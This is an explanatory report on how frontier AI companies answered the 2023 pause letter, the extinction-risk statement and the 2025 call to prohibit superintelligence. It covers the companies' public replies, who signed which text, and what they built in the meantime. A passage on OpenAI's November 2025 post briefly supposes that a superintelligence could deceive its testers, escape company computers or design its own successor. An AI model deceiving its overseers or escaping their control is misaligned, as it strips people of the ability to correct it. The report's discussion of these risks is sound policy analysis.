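# How frontier AI developers have responded to calls to ban superintelligence

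## What were the companies asked to stop?

Superintelligence usually means hypothetical AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and eventually legislators have tried to slow or stop the work that might lead to it. Some asked for a temporary halt to training the most advanced models, and others want a law against superintelligence itself. Their requests concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, especially OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

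The dispute centers on three short public texts: a March 2023 letter requesting a pause, a one-sentence warning about extinction from May 2023, and an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. They differ in substance, so a company that rejected one was not necessarily rejecting the others.

### The terms and the companies

The definition above follows the preamble to the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. The institute's own definitions differ slightly. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), its launch announcement for the statement, defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the preamble uses "essentially all". The institute's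 website now gives the announcement a 2026 date.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Definitions of AGI also vary. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described it as "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task", which is close to superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 2026 bill from two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, sets a low threshold for superintelligence. It would cover systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", so it would forbid much of what other people call AGI.

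Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building their more capable successors, so that progress may speed itself up. It could turn AGI into superintelligence faster than anyone outside a company could react. None of the three texts mentions it, but by late 2026 it had become a separate concern. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, called for immediate limits on its use. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

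When American officials use the term "super intelligence", they may mean any artificial intelligence, including an ordinary chatbot. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order covers official documents and communications. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

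OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and Dario Amodei leads, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and develops its own AI models. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, founded its competitor xAI in 2023, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) noted. xAI makes the chatbot Grok.

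xAI has since changed hands and names. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it on 2 February 2026, in a deal described by Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. It became SpaceXAI that July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. After Trump's order Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported. It was plain xAI when all three texts came out.

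### The pause letter, March 2023

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its staff had written the letter in consultation with outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The signatories called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

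The request was narrower than is often assumed. It covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the signatories wrote that they did not want "a pause on AI development in general". The institute explained in its FAQ that research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. Only "a very small pool of actors" could train anything above GPT-4 at the time, so only they would have had to stop. In response to the complaint that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means, the institute proposed measuring the computation used in a training run, which most researchers regarded as a good proxy for the resulting model's power, and applying the pause above a threshold it did not specify.

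The letter is less clear about what would have ended the pause. During the six months, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, strict enough to make systems that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But the letter does not require training to stay paused until the protocols exist, and the institute conceded in its FAQ that the wider work of governance would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Elsewhere in the letter, the signatories wrote that nobody should build powerful systems before there was good reason to expect benefits and manageable risks. The text therefore supports reading the pause either as lasting six months, as the headline suggests, or as continuing well beyond that until this condition is met.

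The letter also quoted OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now."

### The extinction-risk statement, May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit based in San Francisco, released the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence for experts and public figures to sign. It states that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is not addressed to anyone, sets no deadline or conditions, and does not mention training, companies or any particular model.

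The center did this deliberately. In a short preamble, it explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion" and show those who shared the concern how many others did too. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, went further in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calling for guardrails, new institutions and the kind of cooperation that had reduced nuclear risk. But the signatories, who included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had signed only the one-sentence statement, not Hendrycks's proposals.

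### The superintelligence statement, October 2025

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a new statement, nearly as short as the center's but much more demanding. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists widely agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute has counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

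This text names no addressee either, but only governments can prohibit things, so it is in effect a request for a law. The preamble mentions the companies, describing their stated goal as building superintelligence within the coming decade. The prohibition has no end date, and the institute did not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, how broad it must be, or how to measure public support.

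On that last point it did offer a poll of Americans, released the same day, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%, but that claims too much, because a person can dislike unregulated development without opposing superintelligence. The 64% is the better guide, though it comes from the campaign's own poll.

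The statement's supporters disagreed on what to call it. Tegmark said in the launch announcement that "experts want to ban it". Russell, who had signed, said in the same document, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He said the signatories were only asking for proper safety precautions, since the people building the technology see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction. Semafor also called it a ban in *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), while the Center for AI Safety used "moratorium" in its newsletter.

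The statement calls for a ban in the ordinary sense of the word, even though the prohibition would end once its conditions were met. Russell does have a point, because the statement would put the burden of proof on the developer much as drug regulation does. Regulators keep a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, and hardly anyone calls that a ban on the drug. But a drug company may make and test its drug before approval, whereas this prohibition covers development itself. The statement also requires public buy-in, which is not a safety measure, so a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe would stay illegal if the public did not want it.

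### Why someone might sign one and refuse another

Russell and Bengio signed all three texts. Plenty of people did not, and their reasons need not be hypocritical.

Bill Gates declined to sign the pause letter, saying in April 2023 that asking one particular group to pause would not solve the challenges, but he signed the extinction-risk statement the next month. These positions are consistent because the statement calls for reducing a risk, while the letter proposes one way to do it. The statement supports a pause only if training larger models raises the risk, a halt would lower it, and the halt would hold. A company leader who thinks less careful rivals would carry on can accept the warning and reject the pause. Most of the argument is about whether those rivals would carry on.

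The same goes for the pause and the prohibition. Above its threshold, the pause would have stopped the main business of every frontier developer at once, for a period with a stated minimum. The prohibition would leave any model short of superintelligence alone, including many far beyond GPT-4, and would stop something that nobody had yet built, for as long as the conditions went unmet. So a person might favour six months of caution and balk at an open-ended law. Another might think that models a little better than GPT-4 were harmless and a pause pointless, and still want superintelligence forbidden. (The prohibition has a practical difficulty that the pause mostly avoids. Developers can count the computation in a training run beforehand, but they may not know beforehand whether the run will produce a superintelligence.)

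Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction, did not sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He argued for an indefinite halt instead. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of what someone thinks. Nor does signing the extinction-risk statement show much about what someone is prepared to give up.

### Ban, pause and slowdown

A pause halts some or all frontier training, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. A ban makes it illegal to develop a particular kind of system. One bill can include both. The bill proposed in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

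A coordinated slowdown, which is milder than either, would let development continue more slowly under limits that bind all the leading developers. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 because it believes people cannot prevent it but can buy time to prepare. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition fronted by online video creators, also calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" and does not mention a prohibition.

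Experts cited by Fortune (2026) argued that no company can credibly slow down alone, since it would risk losing ground to less cautious competitors. On this account, the labs want a coordinated slowdown, with government-backed guidance that can verify it and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. This is a serious argument against stopping alone, but a weak one against the pause letter, whose signatories had asked for a verifiable pause by all key actors. The institute guessed in its FAQ that the labs would like a pause but felt unable to take one because of competition. The letter offered no way to get the labs to act together, apart from the hope that governments would step in.

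### Four kinds of response

A company can answer such requests in four ways, and the differences matter when judging its conduct.

A company can fail to reply to a petition. Silence is not the same as a refusal, and it is hard to interpret, particularly when the petition has no named addressee. The company can reject the request by disputing the danger, the remedy or the wording. It can announce that it intends to build superintelligence, which is not strictly an answer to a petition but directly conflicts with the October 2025 statement unless the company also agrees to wait for scientific consensus and public support. Or it can offer to slow down or stop on a condition, usually that its competitors do the same.

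Conditional agreement needs the closest reading because identical wording can reflect different levels of commitment. A company that offers to stop once every rival has stopped gives up nothing if it expects that never to happen, but it may give up a great deal if it is lobbying for rules that would make it happen. One company can also give several of these answers at once, naming superintelligence as its goal in one document and offering in another to approach it more slowly if everyone else will.

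## How did the companies respond in 2023 to the pause letter and the extinction-risk statement?

Elon Musk, who was setting up a new AI company at the time, was the only leader of the five companies to sign the pause letter. None of the companies stopped training in response. Two months later, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the letter, signed the extinction-risk statement. They said little about why they treated the two texts differently, so the comparison is based on a few remarks and on what each company went on to build.

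### Altman's answers for OpenAI

Sam Altman gave the fullest reply. On 13 April 2023, about three weeks after the date on the letter, he was asked about it while appearing by video at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event. "There's parts of the thrust that I really agree with," he said, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023). He pointed out that OpenAI had worked on GPT-4 for more than six months between training and release, partly to study its safety, and said safety standards had to rise as models became more capable.

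Sam Altman's main complaint was that the pause letter "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also called it "sort of silly", because an earlier version had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) reports that he also objected to the letter leaving out other things OpenAI was doing "on top of GPT-4" that raised their own safety issues.

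Altman's complaint about nuance had some merit. The signatories had set their threshold at systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and OpenAI had kept the amount of computation behind GPT-4 secret, so nobody outside the company could have said exactly where that threshold was. But Altman did not suggest a better one, even though his wording implies that he thought a pause was necessary somewhere. When a senator asked him a month later which models a law should cover, he named some thresholds, such as the ability to manipulate people or to help create new biological agents. However, he was proposing that developers of such models need a license, not that anyone stop training them.

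Altman's point about additions to GPT-4 is stronger. In March OpenAI had announced plugins, which let the model fetch outside information and take actions on a user's behalf. Plugins did not require training a bigger model, so the pause would not have covered them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, told a Senate subcommittee in May that plugins had led within weeks to Auto-GPT, a program from outside OpenAI that gives a model access to source code and the internet. He said Auto-GPT frightened him, according to the transcript in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Altman had found a real gap in the letter, but OpenAI was itself making such additions, and he had no plans to stop. He told the MIT audience that releasing "deeply imperfect" systems was worth it because people could then try them and learn about their upsides and downsides.

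Altman testified under oath at the same Senate hearing, on 16 May, that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within the next six months. In June he said at an event in India that OpenAI still had a lot of work to do first and that "we are nowhere close to it", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

The dates matter here. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, so a six-month pause would have ended on 22 September. On Altman's account, OpenAI was not training GPT-5 in mid-April and did not expect to begin before mid-November. If it was not training it in March either, that makes nearly eight months. OpenAI was therefore planning, for its own reasons, to go without a GPT-5 training run for longer than the minimum the signatories had asked for. (There was some evidence against him. In February the bank Morgan Stanley had inferred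 from figures on chip sales that GPT-5's training was already under way. Sworn testimony from the person in charge is better evidence than an inference from chip sales.)

Still, Altman conceded little. He described a plan that OpenAI could change without breaking a promise. The signatories had wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but outsiders had only his word. His assurance covered GPT-5, a name OpenAI could give to any model it chose, and SiliconANGLE noted that he gave no sign of pausing work on the company's other models.

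Altman also did not say that the letter had affected OpenAI's timing. The reason he gave in June was that the company was still looking for the new ideas GPT-5 would need. A shortage of chips may have been another reason. When asked in the Senate whether ChatGPT was meant to keep people hooked, he said OpenAI was so short of chips that "the less people use our products, the better". That shortage would have given the company a reason to put off a huge training run even without the letter.

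Altman also expected OpenAI's models to keep improving in the meantime. He said at MIT that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that "we'll make them better in other ways" (Musto, 2023). If he had been right, a pause defined by the size of training runs would have missed much of the progress it was meant to halt, but he was wrong about the giant models, which kept growing.

In his testimony, Altman rejected a fixed pause. He told the senators that the letter's framing was wrong, because audits and safety standards mattered more than the length of a pause, and that nobody had explained what should happen after the six months. He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it didn't understand and need to stop, but said this had not happened yet, a position that leaves the decision to pause with the company.

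### Google, Anthropic and Meta

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded within days in an interview with the podcast *Hard Fork*, published on 31 March. He would not commit to a pause, saying, "It's not fully clear to me how you would do something like that today" (Fortune, 2023). According to Business Insider, he thought a pause would be nearly impossible to enforce without governments. The signatories had asked for a government moratorium as a fallback, but Pichai did not call for one.

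He did say that AI was too important not to regulate, and he praised the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists worked out voluntary rules for recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. That precedent is awkward for someone declining to pause, because the year before the conference, its organizer Paul Berg and other leading biologists had asked researchers everywhere to halt certain experiments until they understood the hazards better, and researchers complied. The case shows that a field can stop first and write the rules afterwards, which is roughly what the letter proposed. It doesn't prove that AI companies could have done the same, since most of those researchers were academics without shareholders or products.

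DeepMind was still a separate laboratory within Google's parent company when the letter appeared, and became Google DeepMind in April 2023. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, did not sign the letter, but several of its researchers did, including Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. They signed as individuals, and there is no evidence that their signatures changed what the laboratory did.

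Anthropic's leaders did not sign the pause letter either, and the company seems to have published no formal reply. This silence is slightly more informative than it would be for the other two texts, because the letter directly addressed "all AI labs", which included Anthropic. But it does not show whether the company disagreed with the letter's description of the danger, opposed a pause, or objected only to pausing first.

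Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, announced on Twitter that he had not signed the pause letter and disagreed with its premise, after someone added his name without his consent. Altman and Pichai had objected to the letter's proposed remedy, but LeCun denied that there was a danger that would call for one.

### Musk's signature and the founding of xAI

Musk was the letter's most famous signatory. State filings show that he incorporated X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter. In April, Business Insider reported that he had bought thousands of graphics processing units, the chips used to train AI models, for an AI project possibly based at Twitter, which he owned. He announced xAI on 12 July, more than two months before the requested pause would have ended. The company released its first model, Grok, in November.

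Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, said that Musk and others wanted a pause so that they could catch up and sell AI products of their own. (Hoffman had interests here too. He had sat on OpenAI's board until that March and had co-founded another AI company, Inflection.)

Musk is not known to have broken the letter's terms, since his company had no models and was far from surpassing GPT-4. For the same reason, he gave up little by signing. A newcomer could have spent the six months hiring and buying chips, while OpenAI would have had to stop training more powerful models.

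Musk's motives for signing the pause letter are hard to untangle. According to a late-2025 company-by-company review by the Future of Life Institute, he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" as early as 2014, before OpenAI existed and long before he was trying to catch up with it. He could therefore have signed out of worry, rivalry or both. His willingness to pause xAI once it caught up with the leading developers would have been a better test of his sincerity. It caught up within about a year and a half, and he did not pause it.

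### What the companies did during the six months

No major developer announced a pause, and none attributed a delay to the letter. The table shows what each did between 22 March and 22 September 2023, and when it next released a model that matched or beat the original GPT-4.

| Company | During the requested six months | Next model at or above GPT-4's level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Said that it was not training GPT-5; extended GPT-4 with plugins | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023; GPT-5, August 2025 |
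| Google DeepMind | Trained Gemini; Google released the smaller PaLM 2 in May | Gemini Ultra, unveiled in December 2023 |
| Anthropic | Released Claude 2 in July | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 |
| Meta | Released Llama 2 in July | Llama 3.1, July 2024 |
| xAI | Launched in July; began work on Grok | Grok-2, August 2024 |

Google is the only company that clearly did what the signatories had asked companies not to do, which was to train a model "more powerful than GPT-4". It said in May that Gemini was still in training, and The Decoder expected the model to be Google's most powerful to date. When Google unveiled Gemini in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Google was certainly trying to surpass GPT-4, though it could have replied that, given OpenAI's secrecy, it had no way of knowing beforehand whether it would succeed.

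Claude 2, Llama 2 and the first Grok were all less capable than GPT-4, so the companies could have trained them without breaching the pause. Some of the companies may have begun training stronger models before September without announcing it. As far as is publicly known, though, Meta and Anthropic would have given up little by pausing for those six months, yet neither agreed to it. Perhaps they did not want to accept a principle that would bind them later, when they would have more to give up. Or they may have seen no reason to promise anything when Google had declined.

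OpenAI appears to have kept to the plan that Altman described. In May 2024, a year after his testimony, it announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. The Future of Life Institute had already observed, on the letter's first anniversary, that instead of pausing, the companies were investing vast sums in infrastructure to train still larger systems.

Some of the safety work that the signatories wanted began during those months. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. The companies worked on shared rules and more powerful models at the same time, although the signatories had wanted the rules first.

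### Who signed the extinction-risk statement

The May statement's list of signatories is very different from the pause letter's. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, remarked that many leading figures who had not signed the first letter signed the second. The table gives each company's senior signatories on the Center for AI Safety's list, with their titles at the time.

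| Company | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman (chief executive); Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba (co-founders); Mira Murati (chief technology officer); Adam D'Angelo (board member) | |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis (chief executive); Shane Legg (co-founder and chief AGI scientist); Lila Ibrahim (chief operating officer) | Sundar Pichai (chief executive of Google) |
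| Anthropic | Dario Amodei (chief executive); Daniela Amodei (president); Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown (co-founders) | |
| xAI | Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu (co-founders) | Elon Musk |
| Meta | No senior leaders | Mark Zuckerberg (chief executive); Yann LeCun (chief AI scientist) |

The two xAI names were probably added later. Neither appears in an archived copy of the Center for AI Safety's list from 31 May 2023, the day after the launch, and xAI was not announced until July. So at the launch, leaders of three of the five companies backed the statement.

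In its press release, the Center for AI Safety named the companies whose executives had signed the extinction-risk statement and added that "leaders from Meta have not signed". A later copy of the list includes two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science. Meta's leaders doubted the danger, so they had no reason to sign a warning about it or to pause because of it.

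Musk signed the pause letter, which asked for a pause, but not the extinction-risk statement, which made no request. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did the opposite. Musk does not seem to have explained his choice. He was still worried that September, when he told senators there was "some chance" above zero that AI would kill everyone.

Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, signed both the pause letter and the extinction-risk statement. But Stability wasn't developing anything close to GPT-4, so a pause would have disrupted its work no more than Musk's. No chief executive of a company with a realistic prospect of passing GPT-4 that year signed the pause letter.

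### What signing committed a company to

The extinction-risk statement did not commit companies to any action. A chief executive could sign it and believe that the best way to reduce the risk was for governments to pass laws, or for a careful company to reach advanced AI before a careless one.

The signatures were also personal. The center confirmed them by email or through personal contact, but this did not establish that the signatories' employers had agreed to anything. Sutskever, Murati and Schulman all left OpenAI in 2024. When the Future of Life Institute listed OpenAI's signatories in its late 2025 review, it named only Altman, D'Angelo and Zaremba.

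The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said he kept the text short because longer statements can lose their core message and "people might object to small details". He hoped it would prompt more thought about policies. Meyer saw an advantage for the companies, whose leaders could endorse the sentence without limiting their own options. Both accounts are plausible and compatible, since fewer of these people would have signed a more demanding text, as the pause letter had already shown.

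Meyer also mocked Altman for criticizing the letter's lack of nuance and then signing a 22-word statement with hardly any more nuance. The joke is a little unfair, because a request to stop has to specify what must stop, while a vague warning can still be a good one. But Altman's two responses do show that he didn't insist on precision in general, since he accepted a vague text when it required nothing of OpenAI.

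The signatures are evidence that, by May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had considered the risk of extinction from AI and did not dismiss it. Hassabis later said that he had thought carefully before signing, which suggests that he meant it. Anyone who later asked these companies for a pause or a ban could focus on the remedy, because their leaders had already acknowledged the danger.

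Signatories of the extinction-risk statement remained free to soften their warnings. Earlier in 2023, Altman had said that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". The Future of Life Institute judged in its review that he had since tempered his warnings, citing a 2025 essay in which he predicted that living through the arrival of far more capable AI would feel "impressive but manageable".

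## Did any company answer the October 2025 call for a ban?

No company seems to have published a direct reply to the superintelligence statement in the year since its launch, although several have explained in general terms why they are carrying on. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI did not sign it. The closest to an answer is a post OpenAI published two weeks after the launch, which deals with the same questions but does not mention the statement.

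### The launch and the year after it

Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told the Associated Press that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). He said he empathized with them because they were "so stuck in this race to the bottom" that they felt an irresistible pressure to keep going. He wanted instead to stigmatize the race until "the U.S. government just steps in".

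Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI did not immediately respond to the AP's requests for comment that day, according to the copy of the AP story in Broadband Breakfast, *Prince Harry, Meghan Join Call for Ban on Development of AI 'Superintelligence'*. The story does not mention Anthropic, so the AP may not have asked it for comment. Nolan's (2025) report for Fortune that morning, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, named Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as companies pursuing superintelligence but included no comment from them.

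Missing a same-day deadline is weak evidence of anything. Press offices miss deadlines for routine reasons, and a company might well want its lawyers to read a call to ban its main project before commenting.

A year without a reply is stronger evidence, because the companies had many chances to respond. The statement passed 50,000 signatures within weeks, according to the Center for AI Safety. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute checked the list for people from the leading developers and published the results in *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). It found that a few current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but none of their corporate leaders had. It found no signatures from Meta or xAI.

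Altman and Musk had a particular reason to respond, because the institute had published old warnings of theirs alongside the statement, and a hurried reader could have taken both men for supporters. Altman's came from a 2015 blog post in which he described superhuman AI as probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and The Daily Beast repeated it in its coverage.

Around early November, Musk said, "Long-term, AI's gonna be in charge, to be totally frank, not humans." The Future of Life Institute included the remark in its review of the companies. Musk reasoned that people could hardly stay in charge of something vastly more intelligent than all of them combined. The signatories have much the same worry about control, but Musk was making a forecast and did not join them in asking for a law to prevent it.

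Anthropic also spoke publicly about AI in October 2025, when Amodei issued a statement on the company's commitment to American AI leadership. He said the company's work meant speaking "honestly about risks and benefits". He does not seem to have said whether he would support a prohibition under the signatories' two conditions.

A year of silence shows that no leader of the five companies was willing to endorse the prohibition in public, but it reveals little about their reasons. They may have thought the definition of superintelligence was unworkable, or the demand for scientific consensus impossible to satisfy. Some may have agreed with more of the statement than they would admit, which is roughly what Tegmark believed. Companies also had a tactical reason to keep quiet, because anyone who argued against the statement would have had to defend building superintelligence before scientists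 agreed that it was safe, to a public that mostly wanted the companies to wait.

Chief executives of AI companies have signed other public appeals, so a general reluctance to sign petitions doesn't explain their absence from the October 2025 statement. Three of them signed the extinction-risk statement in 2023, and Amodei signed another appeal in July 2026, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories of the July appeal asked the US government to help build the tools that a slowdown would need. Amodei was evidently willing to sign a request about the pace of AI development, so his absence from the superintelligence statement probably reflects a judgment about that text, or at least about the politics of signing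 it.

Tegmark had stopped excusing the companies by then. That July he said they were "sprinting toward a cliff" even though they acknowledged the risks of superintelligence, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### The chief executive who signed

In its November 2025 comparison of eight leading developers, the Future of Life Institute recorded one chief executive as a signatory, Peng Zhang of Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

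Zhang's signature is a counterexample to the claim that nobody running an AI company could risk signing. It also weakens the argument that an American halt would be useless because Chinese companies would never accept one. But it is only one signature, and the institute found none from DeepSeek, a better-known Chinese developer. Zhang also does not speak for the Chinese government, whose agreement any international ban would need.

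Z.ai also had less to lose, much like Musk when he signed the pause letter. It was behind the American leaders, and a ban on superintelligence would have stopped them from pulling further ahead while letting Z.ai improve its existing products. There is some evidence that Zhang was sincere. The institute noted in its review that he and Z.ai's chief scientist, Tang Jie, had acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks and to align superintelligent systems, meaning to make them pursue the goals people intend, but the company's official communications did not discuss extreme risks.

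### OpenAI's post of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, fifteen days after the launch, OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and recommended how companies and governments should address them. The table compares OpenAI's position with the signatories'.

| Question | Superintelligence statement | OpenAI's post |
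|---|---|---|
| What should not happen yet? | Developing superintelligence | Deploying superintelligence |
| What kind of rule is it? | A prohibition | A principle that "no one should" break, with no law proposed |
| What is the safety condition? | Developers will build it "safely and controllably" | The people deploying it can "robustly align and control" it |
| Who decides whether it is safe? | Scientists, by broad consensus | OpenAI does not say |
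| Should development slow down? | It should stop until both conditions hold | An open question for the whole field |
| Must the public agree first? | Yes, there must be "strong public buy-in" | No such condition |

The most important difference is between development, which means building and training a system, and deployment, which means putting it to use, usually by releasing it to customers. OpenAI's wording would allow a company to train a superintelligence first and find out afterwards whether it could control the system. The signatories want evidence of safety before anyone builds one.

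OpenAI wrote that "empirically studying safety and alignment" could inform global decisions, which is a reasonable case for doing that research first. Researchers learn a good deal about controlling a system by experimenting on it. If nobody may build anything close to superintelligence, scientists might never gather the evidence for the consensus that the signatories require. But the statement allows plenty of this research on weaker systems.

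A rule about deployment may apply too late, because a superintelligence could be dangerous before any customer uses it. It might deceive its testers or break out of the company's computers. A company could also use it to design its successor, which would be recursive self-improvement, without releasing anything. OpenAI did not define "deploy" in the post. If it meant the word to include use inside the company, its position is much closer to the signatories' than it looks, though it would still allow the training run.

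OpenAI wrote that "obviously" nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them, and added that "this requires more technical work". So it accepted that neither it nor anyone else had yet met the safety condition. The signatories could have quoted that sentence to support their case.

OpenAI gave "whether the whole field should slow development" as an example of a global decision that safety research could help with as the field got closer to systems capable of recursive self-improvement. It did not say whether the field should slow down, who would make that decision, or what evidence would settle it. The example refers only to the whole field, so OpenAI was not offering to slow down alone.

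OpenAI's position has since shifted somewhat. In 2026, Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Such a body would constrain OpenAI, but creating one is different from prohibiting superintelligence now.

The post contains less about public consent. OpenAI wrote that "the high-order bit should be accountability to public institutions", meaning that this accountability matters most. It expected superintelligence to develop too fast for ordinary regulation to do much, and thought companies would instead need to work closely with "the executive branch and related agencies of multiple countries". For AI at around the level of late 2025, it wanted minimal new regulation and no "50-state patchwork" of laws.

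All of this gives governments a role in supervising superintelligence, but OpenAI did not suggest that the public should agree before it is built. It said people would be able to use AI "within broad bounds defined by society", and that society "should support making these tools widely available". OpenAI treated the public as users of the technology and as people it could win over by demonstrating benefits.

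A defender of OpenAI could reply that the public normally gives or withholds consent through elected governments, and that nobody held a referendum on the internet. That is partly fair, but a government that supervises a company can only correct what the company has already begun, and the signatories argued that superintelligence may allow no second chance. Executive agencies are also further removed from voters than the legislatures that would have to pass a ban.

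It isn't clear whether OpenAI wrote the post in response to the statement. It had been writing about the governance of superintelligence since 2023, and in October 2025 it also announced a goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, which was reason enough to publish something on safety. The Future of Life Institute quoted the post's safety passage in its review without describing it as a reply. Even so, the post is the best evidence of how OpenAI would have answered that autumn. In it, OpenAI agreed with the signatories about the danger and the need for control, but left out the prohibition, the scientific consensus and the public's right to refuse.

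### The subpoenas

OpenAI had already sent the Future of Life Institute a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, over another matter. At least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas from OpenAI by 20 October 2025, two days before the statement's launch, so the subpoenas were not a response to its publication. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* named the institute among the recipients, along with Ekō, the campaign group that ran its own copy of the superintelligence petition.

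OpenAI attributed the subpoenas to its court fight with Elon Musk over the company's move toward a for-profit structure. It suspected him of backing its critics. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, presented the subpoenas as routine fact-finding in that dispute. The Decoder reported that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, told reporters it wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and wanted to know whether their backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors.

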